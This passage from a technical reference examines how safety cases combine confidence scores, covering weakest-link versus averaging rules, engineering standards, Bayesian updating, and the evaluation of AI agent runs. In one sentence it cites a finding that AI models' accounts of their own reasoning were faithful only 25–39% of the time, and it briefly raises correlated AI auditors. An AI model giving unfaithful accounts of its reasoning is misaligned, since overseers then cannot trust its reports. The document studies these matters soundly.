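They want anyone who publishes a combined score to state this parameter, and they recommend the minimum as the default for safety-critical evaluation. But the parameter alone is not enough to reproduce a score. For example, putting half the weight on the highest value and half on the lowest also gives a parameter of 0.5, but the braking example then scores 0.845 instead of 0.885.

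Most of this scale is unusable for a claim that needs all its support. The probability that all the supports are true cannot exceed the minimum, and every ordered weighted average is at least that large. The compromise value of 0.80 and the mean are both above the minimum, so neither is possible. The product and the sum-of-doubts result are both below the bottom of the scale.

### The First Principles Framework

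Gilda and Gilda use the minimum in a scoring method called the First Principles Framework (FPF), which draws on earlier work by Levenchuk. They designed it for software decisions, where a team might otherwise give a casual remark the same weight as a load test. The method adjusts each score before taking the lowest.

| What the team assesses | Possible ratings | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
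| Formality of the evidence | Informal, structured, measured, formally proved | At most 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 or 1.00 |
| How far the team has checked the claim | Untested guess, checked for consistency, tested | At most 0.35, 0.75 or 1.00 |
| Match between the evidence's context and the claim's | Same, similar, different, unrelated | Subtract 0, 0.10, 0.40 or 0.90, but not below zero |
| Expiry date | Current, expired | No change, or set to 0.1 |

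The result is the lowest of the adjusted evidence scores, the adjusted scores of any supporting claims, and the caps. Ten informal opinions therefore cannot raise a claim's score above 0.70, however strongly they agree.

All the numbers in the table are stipulated. Gilda and Gilda say that the formality caps are not arbitrary, and they relate the 0.70 to a finding that AI models' accounts of their own reasoning were faithful only 25–39% of the time. But they give no calculation of 0.70 from those percentages. They also describe the formality levels as defaults that other researchers would need to calibrate.

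The ratings can affect the result as much as the evidence does. The carmaker tested its monitor on staged scenes. Confidence in the monitor drops from 0.70 to 0.60 if an engineer rates those scenes as similar to real roads, and to 0.30 if she rates them as different. Either figure would be the result for the whole braking claim.

The framework's text, FPF's *Trust & Assurance Calculus (F–G–R with Congruence)*, warns against "scale confusion", which includes averaging ordered grades with numerical scores. It treats formality and fit between parts as ordered grades, and requires a penalty that shrinks as the fit improves. Taking the minimum of such grades is legitimate, but subtracting 0.10 for one grade and 0.40 for another requires deciding how much each grade is worth. Gilda and Gilda do not derive those amounts from data.

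The caps are also easy to overlook. In one of Gilda and Gilda's examples, a decision to use the Redis database depends on a benchmark (0.95), a traffic estimate (0.70) and the vendor's documentation (0.90). The mean is 0.85, the product 0.60 and the minimum 0.70. They say that replacing the traffic estimate with a load test would raise the minimum to 0.90. But they rate the documentation as structured evidence, which their own table caps at 0.85, so the minimum should be 0.85.

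### Comparisons on AI benchmarks

Ranking by the minimum score instead of the mean can change a ranking considerably. Gilda and Gilda applied both rules to HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University that compare language models. On HELM Lite, which had 54 models and ten tests, none of the five best models by mean score were among the five best by minimum score, and one model moved 21 places. On a smaller leaderboard with 22 models and five tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th place by mean to 12th by minimum because it scored 0.28 on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

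This shows that the choice of rule matters, but it does not show which ranking is better. The lowest scores on HELM Lite came from a translation test that uses BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. A good translation can have a low BLEU score if it uses different words, so a BLEU score of 0.26 does not mean the same as 0.26 on a multiple-choice exam, but the minimum treats them as equal. Most claims about a model also do not need support from a translation test. Gilda and Gilda would reserve the minimum for cases where failure on one measure undermines another, as when a fluent answer is false.

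*E2A-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about financial charts, is closer to a test of necessary supports because its scoring treats four components as all required. Gemma-4-E2B-It ranked 19th of 20 models when the component scores were multiplied but 6th when they were averaged, because averaging let strong components make up for a weak one. The benchmark's designers rejected using the lowest component score because it did not reflect improvements in the other components.

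The mean sometimes does slightly better than the minimum when the aim is to choose between candidates. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) presents a system that scores each step of a mathematical solution and uses the combined score to select the best of several attempts. The mean did slightly better in the tests, but the developers adopted the minimum because one wrong step invalidates a proof. The mean may have done better because step scores are noisy, and under the minimum a single mistaken low score can eliminate a good solution.

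King and colleagues made the most direct comparison, checking the results against what happened. Their method starts from the claim that an AI agent completed its task. A language model breaks this into smaller claims that should all be necessary, links them to evidence in the record of the agent's run, and estimates the probability of each. A program then multiplies the estimates. King and colleagues also tried other rules on the same graphs of claims and evidence, for 192 runs on office tasks and 187 on programming tasks.

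They measured calibration error by sorting the runs by confidence into ten groups of about equal size and averaging the groups' gaps between stated confidence and actual success rate. They measured ranking by ROC-AUC, which here is how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one.

| Rule | Calibration error, office tasks | Calibration error, programming | Ranking, office tasks | Ranking, programming |
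|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Weakest link | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sum of doubts | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The product had the lowest calibration error of the four rules on both kinds of task, and the mean had the highest. The weakest-link rule was in between, as expected if it often overestimates the probability. The rules differed much less in ranking, where the mean and the weakest-link rule did slightly better than the stricter rules. A team could therefore use any of the four to decide which runs to inspect first, but should avoid the mean if it needs a probability.

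These results do not show that the product is the best rule for safety cases. King and colleagues found that language models asked directly for their confidence in a run were usually overconfident. If the estimates for the smaller claims were also too high, a strict rule would partly cancel the error, and its advantage would shrink with better estimates. The smaller claims were also not always necessary. King and colleagues had three language models check a sample of graphs for office tasks, built by the same model as in this comparison. The three models judged only 42–64% of the smaller claims necessary.

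Combining the estimates by calculation does seem to help. In a separate test on 495 runs, King and colleagues showed the language model the finished graph and asked for a single estimate of overall confidence. The calibration error was 0.35, compared with 0.10 when the model estimated each of the smallest claims separately and the program multiplied the results.

A single wrong estimate can make a cautious result far too low. In one run, an agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system did not allow, and the system rejected the attempt. The agent corrected the status and completed the task. The graph included the rejected attempt but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed company policy received a confidence of 0.10. The overall result was 0.08, although the agent had succeeded. The weakest-link rule would have given no more than 0.10. A person who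 follows the graph from the overall result through the policy claim to the rejected attempt can find the correction in the record and overrule the estimate.

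## How standards combine ratings

Standards often fix the rule for combining ratings, so engineers who follow them cannot choose their own. Some standards combine grades for how well a product resists faults or attacks, and others combine grades for how much harm a failure could do. A widely used method in medicine combines grades for the quality of evidence. Most ratings combined under these rules are not degrees of confidence in a claim. The cautious approach is to take the lowest grade for a product's strength and the highest for potential harm.

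### Grades for a product

FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. A module receives a level from 1 to 4 in each of up to eleven areas, such as physical security and self-tests, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A module at level 3 for physical security and level 2 for everything else is therefore level 2 overall. Its certificate also lists the areas that differ from the overall level, so a buyer concerned mainly about tampering can see that its physical security is rated level 3.

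IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The final draft of the first edition of its Part 2, which covers hardware, is from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1999). It caps the SIL of each subsystem according to two main properties: the number of faults the subsystem can tolerate, and its safe failure fraction, which is the share of its failures that are harmless or that diagnostics detect. *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a smart sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85%. Under the standard's table, one such sensor is limited to SIL 1, while an arrangement that tolerates one faulty sensor can reach SIL 2.

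A safety function that depends on a single chain of subsystems can be rated no higher than the lowest-rated subsystem in the chain. In IEC's example, subsystems at SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 1 make a SIL 1 function. Lundteigen and Rausand call this the weakest link principle and also apply it across types of fault, so hardware at SIL 2 with software at SIL 1 gives SIL 1.

In addition to the lowest-grade test, IEC 61508 requires engineers to estimate how often random hardware faults would defeat the whole function. For subsystems in a chain, the failure rates approximately add up. According to a comparison of standards in *Rationale*, a design guide from the chip maker Microchip, SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000 hazardous failures per billion hours. Three subsystems with 400 each are all within that range, but together they have about 1,200, which is in the range for SIL 1. IEC 61508 uses the weakest-link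 rule for hardware architecture and something close to the sum-of-doubts rule for failure rates, and a function has to pass both.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the caps prevent engineers from using overly optimistic failure rates to justify too simple a design. They also ask what the table of caps is based on, and whether such prescriptive rules could give false comfort. They still find the caps useful for preserving good practice.

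Taking the minimum ignores how many weak parts there are, a weakness that the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 addresses. The standard grades the parts of a control system from level a to level e, with e the best. As Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* explain, engineers start from the lowest level among parts in series. They then use a table in the 2015 edition to account for how many parts have that level. Up to three parts at level d give an overall d, but a fourth lowers it to c.

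### Grades for potential harm

FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 combine ratings of how much harm a security failure could do. Under FIPS 199, a US agency rates the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each property. FIPS 200 then gives the whole system the highest of the three results, a rule known as the high-water mark.

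Suppose an agency runs a system that publishes flood warnings. The text is public, so a leak would have a low impact. A false warning would have a moderate impact, and an outage during a flood would have a high impact. The highest of these ratings applies to the whole system, so the agency starts from the high baseline of SP 800-53. An average would give moderate, which understates what an outage could do. But the agency also starts with strict confidentiality controls that it hardly needs, and it has to justify removing them.

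ISO 26262 treats shared parts similarly. Part 9 covers elements whose parts have different ASILs. Suppose one processor runs the carmaker's braking function at ASIL C and a parking display with no ASIL. The standard labels the display QM because ordinary quality management is enough for it. The carmaker must develop both programs to ASIL C unless it can show that the display cannot interfere with the braking function. The display might interfere by overwriting the braking function's memory, using up its processor time or sending it corrupt data.

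Engineers therefore need evidence about memory protection and scheduling to keep the display at QM. That evidence shows that a fault in the display will not spread to the braking function, but it does not show whether the braking function works.

### Grades for medical evidence

GRADE, a method many medical guideline panels use, comes closest to a weakest-link rule for evidence. A panel rates its certainty about a treatment's effect on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The overall certainty is the lowest rating among the outcomes the panel considers critical to the decision.

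For example, the evidence about a drug might be of high certainty for deaths, moderate for strokes and low for nausea. If the panel considers only deaths and strokes critical, the overall certainty is moderate. If it also considers nausea critical, the overall certainty is low, although no trial result has changed. The list of critical outcomes works like the list of necessary supports in a safety case, and a panel that chooses the critical outcomes badly gets a misleading grade.

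The minimum applies only across outcomes. For a single outcome, the panel rates all the relevant studies together, so one weak trial among several good ones does not automatically set the grade. A body of randomised trials starts with a grade of high, and the panel lowers it for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients.

### When two parts can claim more than either alone

The weakest-link rule is too strict for redundant parts, because the function still works if one of them fails. IEC works through an example with five subsystems, in which two pairs can each do the same job and both feed into subsystem 3.

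| Arrangement | Levels combined | Highest SIL the arrangement can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems 1 and 2, both needed | 3 and 2 | 2 |
| Subsystems 4 and 5, both needed | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Either of these pairs is enough | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| The redundant pairs and subsystem 3, both needed | 3 and 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the better pair alone would support a claim of SIL 2. The other pair lets the arrangement tolerate one more fault, which raises the claim to SIL 3. Subsystem 3 has no backup, so it brings the overall claim back to SIL 2.

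ISO 26262 uses the same idea in the opposite direction. Engineers start from one strict requirement and divide it into two redundant requirements with lower ASILs, which is called ASIL decomposition. The definition quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach* requires "sufficient independence" between the elements that receive them. Microchip's *Rationale* lists the permitted divisions:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
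|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

Each part of a divided requirement keeps the original ASIL in brackets, so half of an ASIL D requirement might be labelled B(D). Independent reviewers still apply the original ASIL when they check the result.

The carmaker's ban on needless hard braking is an ASIL C requirement. Engineers could split it between the camera software at B(C) and a separate radar check at A(C), with the car braking hard only if both confirm an object. The standard accepts this pair for C because each half must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. If the camera software wrongly reports an object, the radar check still prevents the braking. Applying the weakest-link rule to the halves separately would rate the pair A, but that rule is for necessary supports,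 and neither half is one.

The same two parts are not redundant for every hazard. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian, a fault in either part can stop it from braking. In a similar example from Microchip, two identical units must agree before a system acts. Each has a failure rate of 200 per billion hours, and the pair has a rate of almost 400. With this design, the carmaker could therefore use decomposition for needless braking but not for failure to brake. An argument that used the lower grades for both hazards would be wrong even if the two parts were completely independent.

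If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each permitted pair adds up to the original grade. Because the letters have no natural distances between them, this pattern reflects a decision by the standard's committee and does not prove that two B developments are as good as one D.

### What proof of independence requires

The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether both parts can fail for the same reason. Suppose faults make the camera software request needless braking on one drive in 100,000, and make the radar check wrongly confirm the request on one drive in 10,000. If the faults are independent, both occur together on one drive in a billion. If a fault in a shared power supply also causes both errors at once on one drive in ten million, needless braking happens about 100 times as often, even though each part by itself is barely less reliable.

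Independence is harder to show than freedom from interference. To keep the parking display at QM, the carmaker only had to show that the display's faults would not spread to the braking function. For decomposition, it must also rule out common causes that could disable both halves at once. Microchip lists ways to achieve independence under IEC 61508, including using different technologies and not sharing power supplies or maintenance and test procedures. Two copies of the same program would not normally count as independent, because they contain the same mistakes.

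The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has a separate rule for such mistakes, which standards call systematic faults. It rates how well an element's development guards against them on a scale from 1 to 4, called systematic capability. If two elements with capability N are sufficiently independent, engineers can claim N + 1 for the combination. *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, explains that engineers must justify the independence with a common cause failure analysis. Microchip adds that they can use an element in this way only once, so they cannot reach the top rating by combining more and more weak elements.

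Practitioners have questioned whether the standards state this condition clearly. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 has a similar rule about a second systematic fault in another device. On the SystemSafety mailing list, in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* (2013), the engineer Matthew Squair asked whether this rule implied that the second fault was independent, and thought the rule made no sense otherwise.

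The next edition of IEC 61508's hardware part will probably be more explicit. The committee draft, IEC (2025), keeps separate clauses for combining elements and for architectural limits, and adds a mandatory annex on common cause failures. Voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

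The carmaker's case for the lower grades depends on the claim that the camera and radar checks are independent. Engineers could search the evidence graph for a common source, such as a shared clock or a specification that both teams used. If they found one that could make both checks fail, they could no longer claim the lower grades, however good the test results were.

### Whether these rules apply to evidence

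ISO 26262 combines ASILs, and SP 800-53 uses the high-water mark to select a baseline of controls. Neither prescribes the weakest-link rule for combining evidence, and an assessor who has one strong test report and one weak one gets no combined grade from either document.

Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that integrity levels express how much confidence is needed in a system or component. They also determine which development and checking activities a standard requires, so they roughly indicate how much confidence the resulting evidence justifies.

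Graydon also describes a proposal by Weaver that does grade arguments. Weaver assigns each claim and item of evidence a safety assurance level, which runs from 1 to 4 in his examples, and provides tables for combining the levels. He distinguishes premises that each support a conclusion on their own from premises that support it only together. Two conceptually different premises at level 3 can support a conclusion at level 4, much as redundant hardware can justify a higher SIL. Graydon notes that Weaver offers no evidence that the tables are sound, and Weaver presents them as one possible approach that needs further justification.

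A sidebar in FPF Reference's *Part B — Trans-disciplinary Reasoning Cluster*, part of the First Principles Framework specification, states that failed audits in 2021 led developers of aviation and ISO 26262 safety cases to adopt the weakest-link rule for combining risks. The claim is unverified, and the sidebar cites no source and names no audit, company or revised document. It cannot refer to a published revision of ISO 26262, because the current edition dates from 2018 and its successor is still a draft. Some companies might have changed their internal methods after 2021, but the sidebar gives no way to check.

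Other passages in the specification call for caution. One example caps the certainty of a medical review at the lowest GRADE score among the included trials, although GRADE rates all the evidence for an outcome together. Another passage requires a system's reliability to equal the minimum reliability of its parts. But a system that needs two independent parts, each with a reliability of 0.9, has a reliability of 0.81. The specification's description of the minimum as an upper limit is easier to defend. The specification also allows for redundancy by treating a redundant set of parts as a new whole, much as IEC groups parallel subsystems before grading the complete function.

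### A framework that averages

The Trustable Software Framework is a method and a set of tools for arguing that critical software deserves trust. Its users write statements, link them to evidence, and have experts or automatic checks score the evidence from 0 to 1. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* defines an expert's score as the probability that a statement is true. Each higher statement, up to the top, gets the mean score of the statements that support it.

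The tools currently give every supporting statement the same weight. They multiply scores only at the bottom level, for individual items of evidence, according to the documentation of score-json, a software project that uses the framework. If an expert scores an item of evidence at 0.9 and an automatic check scores it at 0.8, the item gets 0.72.

For the braking example, the framework gives 0.885, which is too high to be the probability that all four supports are true. Suppose engineers then modify the monitor and the modified statement awaits review. The framework sensibly scores unreviewed statements as zero, but the mean falls only to 0.71. That is slightly higher than the weakest-link result of 0.70 from before the change, even though a necessary support now has no accepted evidence.

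The layout of the argument also affects the score, even when the evidence is the same. If the engineers group the data, performance and build supports under one intermediate statement, that statement scores about 0.95. Averaging it with the monitor's original 0.70 gives 0.82 instead of 0.885.

The Eclipse Foundation describes the score calculation as work in progress. The algorithm includes a factor for how completely the supporting statements cover the statement above them. This factor could lower the score of an incomplete argument, but it defaults to 1 and users cannot yet set it separately. The documentation recommends using the scores to decide where to work next. A mean can be useful for that, especially if engineers compare releases with the same argument structure. A mean is much less suitable as a release threshold, because improvements to easy statements can hide a fault in a necessary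 one.

*Trustable Software Framework* (2025) reports that Codethink, a British software company, uses the framework to manage the safety case for CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system intended for uses up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. In a message on the Eclipse Foundation's site, the CTRL OS team lists combining scores as one step, alongside expert evaluation and watching for changes in the evidence. Codethink (2025) announced in October that the certification company exida had assessed the framework positively against IEC 61508. In a March 2026 press release, Codethink described a successful assessment of CTRL OS itself as its next milestone. The exida result therefore concerns the method and does not establish that an averaged score measures whether a particular product is safe.

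Averaging also appears in research on safety arguments. Graydon describes work by Denney and colleagues in which confidence that a computation is correct is the mean of confidence in its specification and confidence in a related proof. Both are necessary, because a valid proof against a wrong specification shows only that the software meets that wrong specification. The mean is therefore too lenient here as well.

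## When several pieces of evidence support the same claim

The carmaker has the least confidence in its monitor, and its engineers could try to raise it with a second trial on public roads. Each trial could support on its own the claim that the monitor catches unfamiliar scenes, so a good result in the second should make the claim more credible. Neither the weakest-link rule nor the mean allows for this. If each trial alone justifies a confidence of 0.80, both rules still give 0.80 for the two together. If the second trial alone justifies only 0.70, the weakest-link rule lowers the combined confidence to 0.70 and the mean lowers it to 0.75, even though both trials went well.

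### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right calculation. In its simplest form it uses odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(e | c) / P(e | not c)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a good monitor passes each trial 80% of the time and a bad one passes 20% of the time, so a pass favours the claim four to one. If the engineers start from even odds, one pass gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. A second, independent pass gives 16 to 1, or 0.94. Independent here means that, once we know whether the monitor is good or bad, the result of one trial does not help predict the result of the other.

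Now suppose the second trial only runs the first trial's recordings through the same script. It will pass again whether or not the monitor is good, so its likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at 0.80.

Engineers may not know whether the second trial is independent or merely repeats the first. If there is a 50% chance that it is a repeat, a good monitor that passed the first trial passes the second with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a bad one does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds that the monitor is good become 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. This increase in probability is less than half of what an independent second trial would give.

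The starting probability also matters. If the engineers had initially thought the monitor only 10% likely to be good, two independent passes would raise that to 64%.

### Measures of confirmation

A high probability after a test does not show that the test was informative. If engineers are already 95% sure of a claim, a worthless report leaves them 95% sure. Measures of confirmation avoid this problem by scoring how well an item of evidence distinguishes the claim from its denial. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure from the start of this reference gives each of the monitor trials a score of 0.6.

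Bloomfield and Rushby also describe an older measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which grew out of the statistician I. J. Good's codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so with logarithms to base 10, one pass scores 0.60 and two independent passes score 1.20. Kemeny–Oppenheim scores do not add in this way, and on that measure the two passes together score 0.88.

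To score a second item, an engineer has to take the first as known and compare how likely the second result was for a good monitor that had already passed the first trial with how likely it was for a bad monitor that had also passed. A repeated trial scores zero on both measures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people often find it easier to estimate how likely an observation is if a claim is true than how likely the claim is given the observation.

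### Grouping evidence by source

Provenance determines which calculation applies. Once the engineers have searched the evidence graph for common sources, they can combine the reports in three steps:

1. Put items in the same group if they share a source that could make them wrong together.
2. Give each group one likelihood ratio, however many reports it contains.
3. Multiply the ratios of the groups.

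Suppose the carmaker has four favourable reports on the monitor, each with a likelihood ratio of four. Three are based on the same staged scenes and one on drives on public roads. Counting all four separately gives odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 0.996. Counting the three staged-scene reports as one gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

Engineers who have only a confidence for each group can use Bloomfield and Rushby's product of doubts. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying their doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If static analysis finds only problems that testing would also have found, it adds nothing, and the confidence stays at 95%. The cautious choice for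 redundant supports is therefore to use the highest confidence among them.

The product of doubts gives slightly higher confidence than Bayes' rule because it multiplies the doubts, while Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and counts the starting odds once. For two items at 0.80, the product of doubts gives 0.96 and Bayes' rule gives 0.94.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence that the two methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low if the only worry is that the methods overlap, since overlap would still leave the 95% from testing. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

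### A rule that conserves evidence

*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of grouping into PACT, a system that helps a robot decide whether to go ahead with an action such as handing an object to a person. The robot may ask several AI models, or ask one model about the same camera image several times, but eight agreeing answers about one image still come from a single observation.

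PACT converts each answer into amounts of evidence, one for each possible action. It groups answers that share an origin, keeps the smallest amount for each action in each group, and then adds up the amounts from different groups. Suppose one answer about an image gives 3 units to "proceed" and 1 to "wait", and another answer about the same image gives 2 units to each. PACT keeps 2 for "proceed" and 1 for "wait". If an answer about a separate image gives 4 units to "proceed" and none to "wait", the totals are 6 for "proceed" and 1 for "wait".

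Jin and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the numbers can distinguish a copied answer from an equal answer with a separate origin. They also prove that the minimum is the most generous rule for a group under two conditions:

- A group with one answer keeps that answer's evidence.
- Adding an answer to a group never increases the group's evidence.

A group with only one answer keeps all of that answer's evidence. Adding other answers cannot increase the amount, so the final amount cannot exceed what the first answer gave. Any answer in the group could come first, so the final amount cannot exceed the smallest amount that any of them gave.

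As a result, copying an answer within its group does not change the total, and merging two groups never increases it. These guarantees depend on correct records of where each answer came from. Jin and colleagues also assume that all the amounts are on the same scale and that evidence from separate groups can be added together, but they do not claim that separate groups are statistically independent.

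Taking the minimum can also waste evidence, because one careless analysis of a good recording reduces the whole group's contribution. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Jøsang and colleagues that averages evidence when several sensors observe the same event and accumulates it only across separate observations. Averaging is reasonable there because it evens out errors in repeated readings without counting the event more than once.

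Jin and colleagues tested PACT on 31,200 decisions in 48 simulated scenes. When they made eight copies of a source and kept them in its group, the chosen action never changed, as the proof requires. It changed in 32.3% of comparisons when they labelled the copies as separate sources. They also tested faulty provenance records. At an error rate of 50%, wrongly splitting groups led to wrong approvals in 4.92% of decisions, and wrongly merging them did so in 1.06%. Treating every answer as separate led to wrong approvals in 8.75%. An engineer who is unsure whether two items share a source should therefore probably group them, even though this loses some genuine support.

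The benefits for prediction were mixed. Grouping answers instead of counting each one separately reduced the average share of approved actions that were wrong from 12.5% to 6.9%. This comparison leaves out cases that Jin and colleagues designed to trigger one of PACT's own checks, but they also constructed the opinions in the other cases, so the gain on a real robot could be different. PACT also chose the right action more often than three methods that ignored provenance, but one of those methods had a much lower calibration error (0.09 against PACT's 0.25). Better predictions do not prove that a method has counted the evidence correctly, because in 4 of 12 tests on a handwriting dataset, counting copies as separate sources improved two standard measures of the accuracy of probabilities.

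### Why separate sources fail together

Two teams can share no data, tools or staff and still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without working together. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than independent failures would produce.

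Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet tend to go wrong in the same places. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The probability that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, and the probability that two programs both fail is the average of θ²:

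P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and programs never fail on the rest. One program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, whereas independence would predict one in a million.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For example, a camera may fail in the dark and a radar among metal barriers. If no scene is difficult for both, they never fail together, which is better than independence. The carmaker therefore has reason to choose a second trial whose weak points differ from the first's, since a new team using the same approach may miss the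 same scenes.

Engineers who design redundant hardware often summarise shared causes in one number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that disable all the redundant components at once. If each of two sensors fails with probability q, then approximately

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 5%, both sensors fail together about once in 20,000 demands, compared with once in a million if they were independent. Shared failures (βq) account for almost all of that probability, so adding a third sensor of the same type hardly helps. ASIL decomposition requires independence for the same reason.

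For measurements, correlation reduces the number of sources that effectively contribute. If n equally precise measurements all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred are worth 1.98, and the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. At a correlation of 0.1, ten sources are worth 5.3. Reducing the correlation can therefore help more than adding sources. Correlation is a concern for AI auditors that share a model with the agent they audit. The formula applies to averages of measurements with equal correlations, so it is only a rough guide for a mixture of test reports and expert opinions. It also requires an estimate of r, and a few past results may not be enough to make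 one.

### Arguments with two legs

A two-legged argument supports one claim in two ways that use different evidence and assumptions. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether this diversity could increase confidence in an argument, as it can increase the reliability of a system.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to analyse an example with two legs of evidence. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. An error in the test oracle, which decides whether each test passed, would undermine the first leg, and an error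 in the specification would undermine the second. These errors are likely to be related, since a mistake in the specification can easily lead to the same mistake in the oracle.

In one version of the example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Adding the second leg therefore removes almost two-thirds of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, which is far too optimistic.

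The relation between the assumptions can greatly change the remaining doubt. In another version, the expert is 80% sure that the specification is correct, and both legs succeed. The remaining doubt is 0.0002 if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098 if it is certain to be wrong in that case.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second leg can reduce confidence:

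| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Successful verification only | 0.966 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.967 |

This happens because the expert initially thinks that a perfect system is less than 1% likely and that almost no imperfect system would pass verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright assume that every system passes against an incorrect specification, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to about 4%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, and the tests then lose most of their value as evidence.

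Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these numbers may not be realistic, and they leave open how often the effect occurs in practice. The result still shows that an assessor cannot assume a second leg will help. Before paying for one, the assessor could ask what a pass would suggest about the assumptions behind the first leg. If it would mainly suggest that the specification is too lax, the money might be better spent on checking the specification.

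### Using the worst prior consistent with the evidence

Bayes' rule needs a prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the new evidence. For a system's failure probability, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of values, and few experts can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part an expert can justify. Of all the priors consistent with that part, it uses the one that gives the worst result.

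*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines an argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's software protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would do, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage people seemed to be arguing that if they were reasonably confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid.

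Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is at most p. With probability 1 − x the limit holds, and the worst value it allows is p itself. With probability x the limit does not hold, and the worst value is 1, a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

If the expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the limit she started with. Being 99% confident of one in 100,000 barely helps. The bound is still just over 0.01, because it can never be smaller than the doubt, x. An expert would need 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as true.

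Operating experience makes the bound much less severe. After even one success, nobody can still believe that the system always fails. The worst prior now puts the doubt x on a lower failure probability z, and after n demands without a failure the bound is the largest value, over all choices of z, of

(p(1 − p)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx) / ((1 − p)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx)

A very high z would be worse for the future, but it would make the run of successes hard to explain. The worst z balances the two. Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for p = 0.0005:

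| Demands without a failure | 90% confident of the limit | 99% confident of the limit | 99% confident, including a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
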